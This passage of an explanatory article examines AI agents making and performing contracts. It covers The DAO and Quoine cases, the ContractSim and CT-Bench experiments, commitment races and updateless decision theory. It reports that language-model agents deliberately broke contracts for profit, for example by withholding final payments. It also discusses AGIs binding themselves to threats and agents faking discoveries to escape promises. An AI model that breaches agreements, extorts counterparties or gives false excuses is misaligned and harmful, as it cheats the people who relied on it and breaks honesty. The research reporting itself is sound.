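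This approach is closer to asking what a particular person would have wanted than to applying one default to everybody. It may work well between the restaurant and its own agent, but less well between the restaurant and the farmer. The restaurant's agent could conclude that the restaurant would never have agreed to frozen peas, while the farmer's agent, following the same values, could conclude that the farmer would never have promised fresh ones after a hurricane. Honesty and concern about harm limit what each agent may do to the other side, but they don't determine which reading is right. To settle that, the agents need a rule that both sides could have known when they made the deal.

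## How have software and AI agents performed contracts?

Contracting parties can write a rule as code so that both sides know it in advance. In 2016, the members of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, put their money into a smart contract whose code determined who could withdraw how much. A year later, trading programs on a Singapore exchange made deals at about 250 times the market price. In both cases, the software did what its code required in a situation its programmers had not foreseen.

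### The DAO

The fund's code paid out money before it updated the member's balance. Fortune (2026) compares this to a cash machine that allows repeated withdrawals because the balance hasn't changed yet. The attacker's program requested the same money again after each payout, before the code updated the balance. With a balance of 10, fifty such requests would pay out 500. The attacker drained ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $60 million.

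The code had an instruction for this case, but as with the peas after the hurricane, it was one that nobody would have wanted.

A delay in the code gave people time to respond. The attacker had moved the ether into a new "child" fund, which could not release money during its first weeks. On 17 June, Ethereum's creator announced that the attacker would not be able to withdraw anything for about 27 days (Buterin, 2016, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*). If the payout had been instant, the attacker could have sold the ether within hours, and reversing the theft might have meant taking it from innocent buyers.

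No authority could return the money. According to Fortune (2016), a group of friendly hackers tried to steal it back and partly succeeded. Developers also proposed a *hard fork*, a change to Ethereum's software that would rewrite the ledger. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no single body, including the Ethereum Foundation, could make this decision, and that no decision was the right one.

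The fork on 20 July moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the friendly hackers' contracts into a new one, where members of The DAO could reclaim their money. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85% of miners, who run the computers that record transactions, were working on the new version. Those who objected could keep using the old ledger, which became a separate blockchain called Ethereum Classic (Junion, 2021, *The DAO hack*).

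The code gave nobody the right to reverse a payment, so in effect the residual control right lay with the people who ran the network. They could use it only if most of them agreed, and they had an unusually strong reason to agree because the stolen ether was about 4% of all the ether in existence. A restaurant that lost $200 through a badly written pea contract could not expect thousands of people to agree to rewrite the ledger for it.

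### Quoine v B2C2

B2C2, a trading company, sold cryptocurrency on an exchange run by another company, Quoine. It used a program that was meant to run with hardly any human attention and normally calculated prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. The program's designer, Maxime Boonen, realized that there might sometimes be too few offers, which would make the program stop, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether.

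In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the offers on its exchange. Over the next six days, the existing offers ran out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, so it bought ether for them at the best available price. Soon that was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price of 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

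In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine, an exchange, had broken its contract. Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible". Quoine asked the court to imply a term that would let it reverse trades at abnormal prices after a technical failure. But the court could imply a term only where the parties had left a gap, and an express term already covered the point.

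Quoine had also stated on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". It had not told users that this statement changed their contract, and the majority thought it applied only when the system miscalculated a price. Here, both sides' programs had traded at the prices their rules produced.

The harder question was whether a mistake made the trades invalid. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over. The majority therefore considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, and whether he or B2C2 learned anything more before the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that.

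The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The majority concluded that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". Under this test, a programmer who never imagined how an extreme trade could arise is in a better position than one who did, unless a court finds that the first programmer should have imagined it.

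One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He thought the court should ask what Boonen would have thought had he known the circumstances of the trades. The answer seemed clear, because the next morning Boonen sent Quoine an urgent email about a "major" database breakdown. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. His approach offers relief for events that nobody foresaw, but it makes completed trades less certain. B2C2's software, for example, had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

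Boonen's fallback applied whenever there were too few offers, whatever the cause. Triantis argued that contracts can cover consequences in the same way. The fallback worked as Boonen intended, but it kept the program trading when it might have been better to stop. Quoine's automatic purchases had no comparable protection. Even a limit of 1 bitcoin per ether, 25 times the market price, would have blocked all 13 trades.

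Quoine was technically able to undo the trades but had no right to, so it faced a claim for damages. The DAO's members were in a different position, because no court had to approve the fork and enough miners supported it. Quoine would probably have avoided the lawsuit if the exchange's terms had clearly given it the right to cancel trades at extreme prices.

Boonen's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always led to the same price. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A language model can propose a price or a clause that its developers never considered, so asking what they knew may reveal little about why the model proposed it.

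### A supply contract between language models

Agents built on language models can also write terms that Boonen's program could not, such as price limits and exceptions. Sajja and colleagues studied how well they do this in ContractSim, the simulation that produced the catering contracts described earlier. In the simulation, a customer with a $200 budget needs pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The two have up to 50 rounds to agree on prices, deliveries and payments. The contract then runs for 11 weeks, in which payment and production alternate. Only the caterer sees what ingredients cost and how many are lost.

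In the easiest setting, a pizza is worth $12 to the customer and its ingredients always cost $4. In the hardest setting, the ingredients cost $6 on average, and only about three quarters of what the caterer orders arrives. Each pizza then costs about $8 before any spoilage, so the possible gain falls from $8 to $4. A caterer can also easily promise more than it can deliver.

Sajja and colleagues compared the agents with two simple models of negotiation. In one, both sides reveal everything they know and find the best contract that they can keep at least 95% of the time. This gives an upper limit on what honest negotiators could achieve. In the other, each side keeps its information private, starts with an ambitious target and gradually lowers it. If *a* is the opening target, *m* the payoff from walking away and *T* the deadline, the target at time *t* is

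*m* + (*a* − *m*) × (1 − (*t*/*T*)^(1/β)).

The number β sets how quickly the negotiator concedes. With *a* = 60, *m* = 20 and β = 1, the target drops to 40 halfway through the talks. With β = 2, it reaches 40 a quarter of the way through.

The language models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, negotiated in all nine pairings of customer and caterer. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left at least one side no better off. In the hardest setting, only 3 of the 9 pairings negotiated contracts that left both sides better off on average. The gradual-concession model found such contracts even in that setting, without either side revealing its private information, so good deals existed and could be found despite the secrecy.

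Part of the problem was that the agents left out contingency clauses. A contract in ContractSim can let the caterer substitute one dish for another, carry a shortfall over to a later week, or accept a lower payment after delivering too little. It can also end all dealings after a breach. The best contracts with such clauses left the parties better off than the best contracts without them, at the same level of reliability. The effort of drafting can hardly explain the omission, since a language model needs very little computation to write an extra sentence. When the researchers asked for such clauses, the agents added them, but this did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep, which suggests that choosing a useful clause is harder than writing one.

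### Breaking promises for profit

To separate performance from negotiation, Sajja and colleagues also gave the agents 180 ready-made contracts. Their partner in these games was often a *conditional complier*, a program that earns as much as it can while keeping the contract, but stops cooperating if it sees a breach. A second conditional complier provided the baseline for comparison. The results for agents playing the caterer were:

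| Caterer | Average profit | Profit without gains from breach | Games with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9 | 41.1 | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 44.9 | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.7 | 39.5 | 16.1% |
| Conditional complier | 49.0 | 49.0 | 2.8% |

Even the conditional complier breaks a few contracts, because bad luck can make delivery impossible. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than the conditional complier, but only because they broke more contracts.

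Customers did the same. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 366 as the customer, compared with 344 for the conditional complier, and broke the contract without provocation in 90% of games. It typically withheld the last payment once it had all the food. The game ends with a payment week, so the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return. Paying earlier would only give the caterer a similar incentive, because it could keep the money and skip the last delivery.

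The agents were about as likely to break a contract when a careful caterer could comply 95% of the time as when it could comply only 55% of the time, so the difficulty of complying does not by itself explain the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, 94% of customers' breaches looked deliberate, compared with 56% of caterers'.

But the researchers had told the agents only to maximize their own payoff, and the agents faced no court or loss of reputation if they breached. When the researchers forbade unprovoked breaches or told the agents they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell from 16–90% to 2.8–13.1%. The agents' payoffs fell too. Customers earned close to what the conditional complier earned, as one would expect if they had only given up the gains from cheating. Caterers earned much less than it did, so they were also worse at running the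 business within the terms of the contract.

### Contracts as code and as conversation

Instructions helped in ContractSim, but the other party can't easily check what instructions an agent has received. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts that the game enforces. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two agents cross a board of 16 squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other's help. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left.

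Both agents can finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, each needs the other's help on another 20, and only one needs help on the remaining 40. In the main version of the game, an agent promises to pay for a square when its partner reaches it, but can break the promise at that moment. This creates a hold-up problem, because an agent that helps first may get nothing in return. Without a contract, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises on average.

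Wyse and colleagues tried three kinds of contract. In one, the agents agreed on which squares each would pay for, and a program made the payments automatically. An agent without the necessary chip lost its entire score, whatever the reason. In another, the agents reached the same sort of agreement but left it as a conversation, and a separate language model acted as judge, reading the conversation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered it. In the last, code transferred some of an agent's points to its partner when the agent reached the goal. The researchers also ran a version of the game in which agents swapped chips on the spot. The average joint scores, as a share of the highest possible, were:

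| | Promises to pay later | Immediate swaps |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 81% |
| Code that pays for squares | 89% | 84% |
| Conversation read by a judge | 75% | 73% |
| Code that shares points | 78% | 82% |

Code that paid for squares helped most when agents would otherwise have had to trust a promise. On boards where the agents depended on each other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with this code, 61% with no contract, and 46% with a conversation.

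The judge wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, so unreliable judging does not seem to be the main reason that conversations did so badly. The agents also agreed to cover about as many squares in conversation as in code, roughly 1.3 each. But each agent needed help with two squares, so both kinds of contract were incomplete and the agents had to make further deals during the game. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 with code, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with a conversation. When agents refused a deal after a conversation, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% under code. They often treated an agreement with gaps as if it already provided everything they needed.

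On boards where only one agent needed help, the code also raised that agent's average score by 68% compared with no contract, but it didn't significantly raise the stronger agent's score. The stronger agent could have asked for more in return, but often settled for an equal exchange of squares. Contracts over points were less equal, and on 39% of these boards only one agent received any points from the other. But sharing points made some agents more reliable. Where one agent controlled the squares next to the goal, its rate of broken promises there fell from 30% to 21%.

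The six models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B, each playing against a copy of itself. All date from 2025 and are far behind the best models of December 2026. The models in ContractSim are much closer to the best, but they predate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Gemini 4.

Newer models would probably plan better routes and make fewer promises they can't keep, but they may be no more likely to keep promises they would gain by breaking. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most successful customer in ContractSim and also the least reliable. The agents that Yao and colleagues tested ran on newer models, and they too invested only when they could collect the gains.

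Stronger enforcement could stop such breaches, but as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, enforcing a clause cannot fix an agreement whose terms are wrong.

### Renegotiation and real surprises

Neither ContractSim nor CT-Bench tested whether agents can repair a bad agreement themselves. In ContractSim, the two sides could not communicate after signing. In CT-Bench, they could make extra deals but not change the contract. Both papers leave renegotiation to future work.

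This affects how to interpret some of the breaches. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped. Suppose the customer still owed 10, the ingredients cost 14, and the food was worth 24 to the customer. If the customer instead paid 19, each side would gain 5 from completing the contract. Two businesses might well have agreed to the higher price, but the caterer in ContractSim could only perform at a loss or break its promise.

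Renegotiation could also make matters worse. Only the caterer knows what the ingredients cost, so it could invent a price rise and demand more money from a customer who had already paid for most of the food. An agent willing to withhold a final payment might be just as willing to reopen a contract for no good reason. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

They also contain no unforeseen contingencies like the one that struck The DAO. The caterer knows the probability of every price, loss and amount of spoilage from the start, and the boards in CT-Bench never change. Wyse and colleagues warn that precise code may work less well when people can't foresee every outcome. To test this, researchers would have to introduce an event that neither the agents' instructions nor their contract mentions, and compare agents that are allowed to reopen the deal with agents that aren't.

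## Should an AI agent revise a commitment after discovering something new?

When something happens that a contract does not cover, an AI agent can ask its partner for new terms, but an agent that made a commitment on its own must decide for itself whether the discovery releases it. Others who can predict that decision will exploit it or rely on it from the start. Researchers have studied this problem mainly through simple games and thought experiments.

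### Why an agent might commit too early

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An AI system committed to erasing private information is easier to trust, and agents that carry out complex conditional promises could help with incomplete contracts. But the same ability makes extortion easier and can leave people without recourse when the stakes are high.

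In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considered agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats. Reputation usually limits this behavior, since a child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying. Where reputation matters less or the stakes are very high, the agent that commits first can dictate terms to those who learn of its commitment, just as the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins a game of Chicken.

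An agent commits "first" here if it settles its policy before it learns, or works out, what the others have committed to, regardless of clock time. Thinking about an opponent can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to commit while it still knows little. All the agents would do better if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing before the rest.

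Kokotajlo imagined two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's, that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Suppose they must divide 10 units of a resource, and the first can use all 10 but the second at most 6. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them 5. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first receives 6.25 and the second 3.75. If the first AGI follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they demand 11.25 units in total. Each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments lead them to war.

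Kokotajlo argued that an AGI could bind itself to a threat far more easily than a person can, by changing its own code, and that some AGIs might be harder to retaliate against. He was responding to the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which was harmless only because she could not make herself do it. In 2019 Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but a year later he ranked them among the most important things to think about.

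### What an updateless agent does

Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, first described the idea on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, the agent follows the best policy from observations to actions, as judged by its prior, the probabilities it held at the start. In symbols, it chooses the policy π that maximizes

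*E*ₚ(*u* | π),

where *u* is its utility and the expectation uses the prior *p*, whatever the agent has learned since.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this question with a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. A being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying looks like a pure loss. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

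An updateless agent still learns from what it sees, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stressed in a reply to Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). For this agent, learning means reacting to new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Its policy can specify one action if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, much as a complete contract assigns an action to every state. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the agent has to decide in advance, when it knows least, which information its actions will depend on, and it may choose badly.

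Demski and colleagues proved that an agent that chooses its whole policy in this way never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. Any behaviour the agent could produce by changing its own code is therefore available without the change, and is just as good for the agent. But the proof takes the agent's prior as given, so it does not cover an agent that comes to think its prior left something out.

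### Alice and the driver who always dares

Macé and colleagues study this case with a game of Chicken between an agent, Alice, and an opponent who predicts her perfectly. The opponent moves first, and Alice sees the move before making her own. She gets 0 if the opponent swerves and she dares, −1 if the opponent dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare.

If Alice's policy is to swerve whenever the opponent dares, the opponent will foresee this and dare, so she will get −1. If her policy is to dare no matter what she sees, the opponent will swerve and she will get 0. She therefore commits to daring.

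Some opponents, however, dare whatever Alice does. Macé and colleagues call them "crazy", though in more realistic cases such an opponent might have bound itself to a principle of fairness that Alice has never thought of. Let *p* be the probability of meeting an opponent of this kind. Alice's two policies are then worth:

- always dare: *p* × (−10) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −10*p*
- swerve if the opponent dares: −1, against either kind of opponent

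She should swerve if *p* is greater than 1/10. If *p* is 1/2, for example, daring has an expected payoff of −5 and swerving has a payoff of −1. The threshold is the loss from swerving divided by the loss from a crash, so if the loss from a crash were 100 instead of 10, she should swerve if *p* is greater than 1/100.

When Alice made her commitment, she expected the other driver to swerve. Only when the other driver doesn't swerve does it occur to her that some drivers might never do so, and she now has to decide whether to go through with her plan.

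An agent that was not updateless would swerve, because −1 is better than −10. But every opponent who foresaw this would dare, so the agent would get −1 every time, even if only one opponent in a hundred was stubborn. A policy of always daring would then lose only 0.1 on average.

### Three versions of updatelessness

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores its discovery and keeps to its plan, so Alice dares and crashes. If a discovery shows that the planned action is impossible, Macé and colleagues suggest that the agent could follow the closest plan that is still possible. The more serious objection is that everything the agent does later follows from a plan it made when it knew less.

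An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what it should have committed to at the start if it had conceived of everything it conceives of now. It replaces its prior with the one it should have had, then follows the policy that looks best under that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. Macé and colleagues call this version *ex-ante optimal*, meaning best as judged before the game began.

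The sight of the other car makes Alice aware of stubborn drivers, but unlike in ordinary learning, she does not then treat it as evidence that she has met one. If she thinks she should have set *p* at 1/2, she swerves. If she thinks she should have set it at 1/20, she keeps going and crashes, because at that value daring loses 0.5 on average and swerving loses 1. Open-mindedness therefore releases an agent from a commitment that turns out badly only if the commitment was a mistake from the start, given what the agent has since thought of.

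But an opponent that is not stubborn can exploit Alice's willingness to revise her policy. If it predicts that she will swerve once she thinks of stubborn drivers, it dares so that she will think of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if some opponent does best by making it aware of something and the agent's revised policy leaves it worse off against that opponent than its old one would have.

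They therefore define an *unexploitable* version. This agent revises its policy like the previous one, unless doing so would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to the policies it accepted before the discovery. In this game, it dares. With *p* at 1/2, the three versions compare as follows:

| Version | Opponent who predicts and responds | Opponent who always dares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
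| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded, ex-ante optimal | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −5 |

The game shows that an agent can't always be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. The two conflict when an opponent can make the agent aware of something that changes its policy in the opponent's favour, and the new policy is worse against that opponent but better on average across all the opponents the agent might have met.

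Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version because they think the unexploitable version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice had known about stubborn drivers from the beginning, she would still have chosen to swerve and lost 1 to opponents who foresaw it. She would have accepted that loss to avoid losing 10 to the others.

However, Macé and colleagues give some reasons why an open-minded agent might want to fix its policy for good. A fixed policy takes less computing and may be easier for other agents to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The agent may also fear that it will later come to hold beliefs or preferences it now rejects.

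### Choosing the probabilities again

Alice's decision depends on whether *p* should have been above 1/10, and she has only just thought of the possibility. One simple principle gives every hypothesis the same probability, which would make *p* 1/2. Macé and colleagues call this example unrealistic. They find it slightly more realistic for Alice to consider how her opponents came to be as they are, such as whether evolution might have made some of them prefer crashing.

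Philosophers and economists have proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which a discovery should not change the relative probabilities of the possibilities one already knew. Suppose Alice thought there was a 75% chance that an opponent was cautious and a 25% chance that the opponent was bold. If she then discovers a third type, stubborn, and gives it a probability of 20%, the rule lowers the other two to 60% and 20%, keeping their ratio at three to one. But the rule does not determine how probable the new type is, which Alice needs to know. Critics have also argued that the old ratio should sometimes change. For example, if Alice discovers that drivers may be competing for a prize, she may have reason to think that bold drivers are more common relative to cautious ones than she had supposed.

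An agent may have little reason to stick with its first prior. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski (2024) imagines people who want to give an AI their own prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. If acting on the wrong one could be catastrophic, they would want the AI to find out which is right and switch to it, rather than weigh both equally forever. Demski argues that any agent is in a similar position if it is unsure which prior it should have started with.

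Demski also asks how long an agent should honour beliefs that have turned out wrong. In a repeated version of counterfactual mugging, the being returns every week, cites the same coin toss and asks for another $100. Had the coin landed the other way, it would have given the agent $10,000 for each payment it predicted. By its prior, an updateless agent should go on paying forever. Demski suggests treating the two outcomes of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and will face the request five times. If it pays *n* times, it ends up with 500 − 100*n* dollars in one outcome and 500 + 10,000*n* in the other. Nash's rule selects the *n* that maximizes the product of these amounts:

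| Payments | Wealth where it pays | Wealth where it gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. Demski calls this only a toy calculation, but it shows that an agent can take a position between keeping a commitment forever and dropping it at the first regret. A commenter on the post objected that no general rule can separate safe changes of mind from ones that others will punish. Demski was willing to assume that nobody punishes an agent for revising its prior, as long as the resulting theory also behaves fairly sensibly when somebody does.

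### Can opponents exploit an open mind?

Macé and colleagues' proposal drew two main objections on LessWrong. The commenter Dagon argued that in the usual version of Chicken, any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice is sure that her opponent is rational and has not yet committed, she should bind herself completely, because a way out can only help the opponent. If she is not sure, she should account for that uncertainty when she commits.

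The reply was that an open-minded Alice does lose something to opponents who exploit her, but gains more on average, as judged by the prior she now thinks she should have had. This answers Dagon only if that prior is reasonable. If Alice is so shocked by her discovery that she sets *p* at 1/2 when only 2% of drivers are stubborn, she will swerve and lose 1, although she would have lost only 0.2 on average by daring.

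Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness does not end the race. If agents revise their priors whenever they learn of a strange new strategy, others have a reason to adopt such strategies and make sure the agents notice them. A bully could threaten an open-minded agent, expecting the threat to widen its awareness and lead it to give in. A defender of the proposal replied that open-mindedness only encourages others to point out things the agent would have wanted to know at the start. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that an agent's beliefs about what it should have assumed are harder to change than its current beliefs, but he doubted that this solves the whole problem.

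His objection is strongest if the number of stubborn opponents depends on how agents like Alice behave. Suppose that 20% of drivers would commit to always daring if such agents were known to give in, but only 5% would if such agents were known to hold out. If Alice takes the 20% as fixed, she will calculate an expected loss of 2 from daring and 1 from swerving, so she will swerve. But a policy of holding out would reduce the share to 5% and her expected loss to 0.5. An open-minded agent can account for this because it compares whole policies rather than single moves, but it has to estimate how a kind of opponent it has only just discovered would respond to each policy.

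Soto sees a trade-off that no version of updatelessness removes. The more an agent's actions depend on what it learns, the better it can respond to its circumstances, but the more easily others can manipulate it. On this view, open-mindedness is a way of choosing which partial commitments look safe, and agents with different priors will choose differently. A commenter defending open-mindedness on Soto's post replied that an agent with a specific reason to expect harm from revising can include that reason in its calculation, and may then decide not to revise. Without such a reason, the commenter argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that revising does more harm than good.

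The game also assumes that Alice's opponent predicts her perfectly. Macé and colleagues count an opponent who dares because of a wrong prediction as stubborn. If ordinary opponents mispredict Alice more than one time in ten, that alone makes always daring a bad policy. Few agents in a real race could be confident that their opponents predict them that accurately.

### Allowing for a danger without naming it

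Dagon also suggested that Alice could protect herself before she discovers anything. If she knows that her picture of the game is imperfect, she can be more cautious, which amounts to using different probabilities. The defender of open-mindedness agreed that she should include a catch-all, and that this could prevent some bad commitments. But a catch-all doesn't settle what she should do when she later thinks of stubborn drivers in particular. She can still judge her commitment either by her old prior or by the one she now thinks she should have had.

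A catch-all would do for Alice roughly what Maskin and Tirole's number-based contract does for the power plant and the mine, though Macé and colleagues do not discuss contracts. If Alice had assigned a probability above 1/10 to "daring ends in −10 for some reason", she would have planned to swerve without imagining a stubborn driver, and she would not have needed to revise her plan when she met one.

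This works only if she can estimate the numbers. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows it may be missing something. Like the person in Karni and Vierø's theory, it needs a probability and a value for a surprise, but here the probability can differ from one action to another. Suppose that swerving is safe and costs 1, and that daring costs nothing unless there is a surprise:

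| Alice's estimate of a surprise | Value of daring | Her plan |
|---|---|---|
| 15% chance, worth −10 | −1.5 | Swerve |
| 5% chance, worth −10 | −0.5 | Dare |
| 15% chance, worth −4 | −0.6 | Dare |

If the first line is correct, a mistake about either number is enough to put her on course for a crash. Erring on the side of caution can also hurt an agent, because one that always fears the unknown will never commit to dare, and every opponent who can predict this will take 1 from it.

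Experience can help with such estimates. In *Unintended Consequences*, the agent updates its estimate of how likely surprises are as it sees the results of its actions. An agent that has made a thousand similar purchases might know that about 2% went wrong for reasons it had not considered. But an agent in a commitment race binds itself before it has such a record, so its catch-all is least reliable when it most needs one.

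### Revision without consent

Unlike renegotiation, a revision can leave the other side worse off, depending on what the agent committed to do. Alice's commitment to dare works as a threat, so the other driver would gladly let her drop it. But dropping a promise can hurt someone who relied on it.

Suppose an AI agent commits to pay 8 for the adaptation in the original hold-up example, which costs the seller 6. After the seller has spent the 6, the agent thinks of another way to do the job, which makes the adaptation worthless. If it needed the seller's consent to cancel, the seller could insist on payment. If it can revise its commitment alone and pay nothing, the seller loses 6. Let *r* be the probability that this happens. The seller's expected profit is

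(1 − *r*) × 2 − *r* × 6 = 2 − 8*r*,

so the seller will not adapt the product if *r* is above 1/4. An agent that is too ready to revise its promises brings back the hold-up problem.

Open-mindedness gives the seller some protection, because the agent asks what it should have committed to at the start, not what would suit it best now. At the start, the agent needed the seller to invest, so if it had thought of the alternative then, it might have promised to cover the seller's cost if it cancelled. An agent that follows the open-minded standard would therefore pay the seller's cost of 6 before backing out. The seller would break even in that case, and so would still have a reason to adapt the product.

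A court filling a gap in a contract may ask what both parties would have agreed to. The agent asks a similar question, but only about what it would have wanted itself, so it considers the seller's interests only as far as it needed the seller's cooperation or happens to care about the seller.

There is also no court to check that the discovery is real. When Transatlantic sued over its detour around Africa, the judges could establish that the Suez Canal had closed. But the seller usually cannot see an agent's past reasoning, so it cannot tell whether the agent had already thought of an alternative when it made the promise. An agent that had could claim to have just discovered it. Even an honest agent has less reason to think ahead if it can excuse itself from whatever it failed to consider, and in a commitment race it already has a reason to think too little.

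A closed-minded agent would avoid these abuses, but it would also carry out a disastrous commitment that both sides wanted to drop. Requiring the other side's consent to any change would protect the seller and still let the agents drop such a commitment, if they can reach each other and agree in time.

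## Can AI agents build renegotiation into their commitments?

Two agents may both want to drop a commitment that has turned out badly, but have no time to negotiate a new one. They can prepare by writing a renegotiation procedure that runs automatically into their commitments. Most research on such procedures assumes that each agent can inspect the other's commitment before either acts.

### Programs that read each other's code

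In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The program takes the other player's code as input and returns an action, so it works as a conditional promise. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version used in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so neither can believe an ordinary promise to cooperate.

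The program CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 3 each. If one player instead submits a program that always defects, CliqueBot defects too, and that player gets 2. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the program game, although it is not one in the original game. The promise to cooperate needs no court, because a player can break it only by submitting a different program, and CliqueBot would then defect.

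Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, they will defect against each other. More robust programs search for a proof that the other will cooperate, or simulate it. For example, a program might cooperate outright 5% of the time and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but the chain ends when one reaches the 5% case, after 20 steps on average. With three players, each program would have two others to simulate, so each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the simulations can then multiply without end.

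### Making a conflict less costly without settling it

Readable code makes a deal credible but doesn't determine which deal to make. In Chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will agree even to a coin toss over who goes first, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how the players conduct a conflict that leaves nobody worse off, however the conflict would have gone. In their example, two countries both want to annex a desert where geologists have found oil. Each sends a representative, who either demands the desert or refrains. If both representatives have armies and demand it, the countries go to war. The countries can agree to leave their armies at home and tell the representatives to bargain as if a clash would still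 be as bad as war:

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives act on | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but clashing demands now do no harm. Each country's instruction applies only if the other country has given the same one, since otherwise one country could send an army against an undefended neighbour.

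In symbols, let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the representatives play the game Γ, and let **u** be the countries' payoffs. A new game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement if

**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ))

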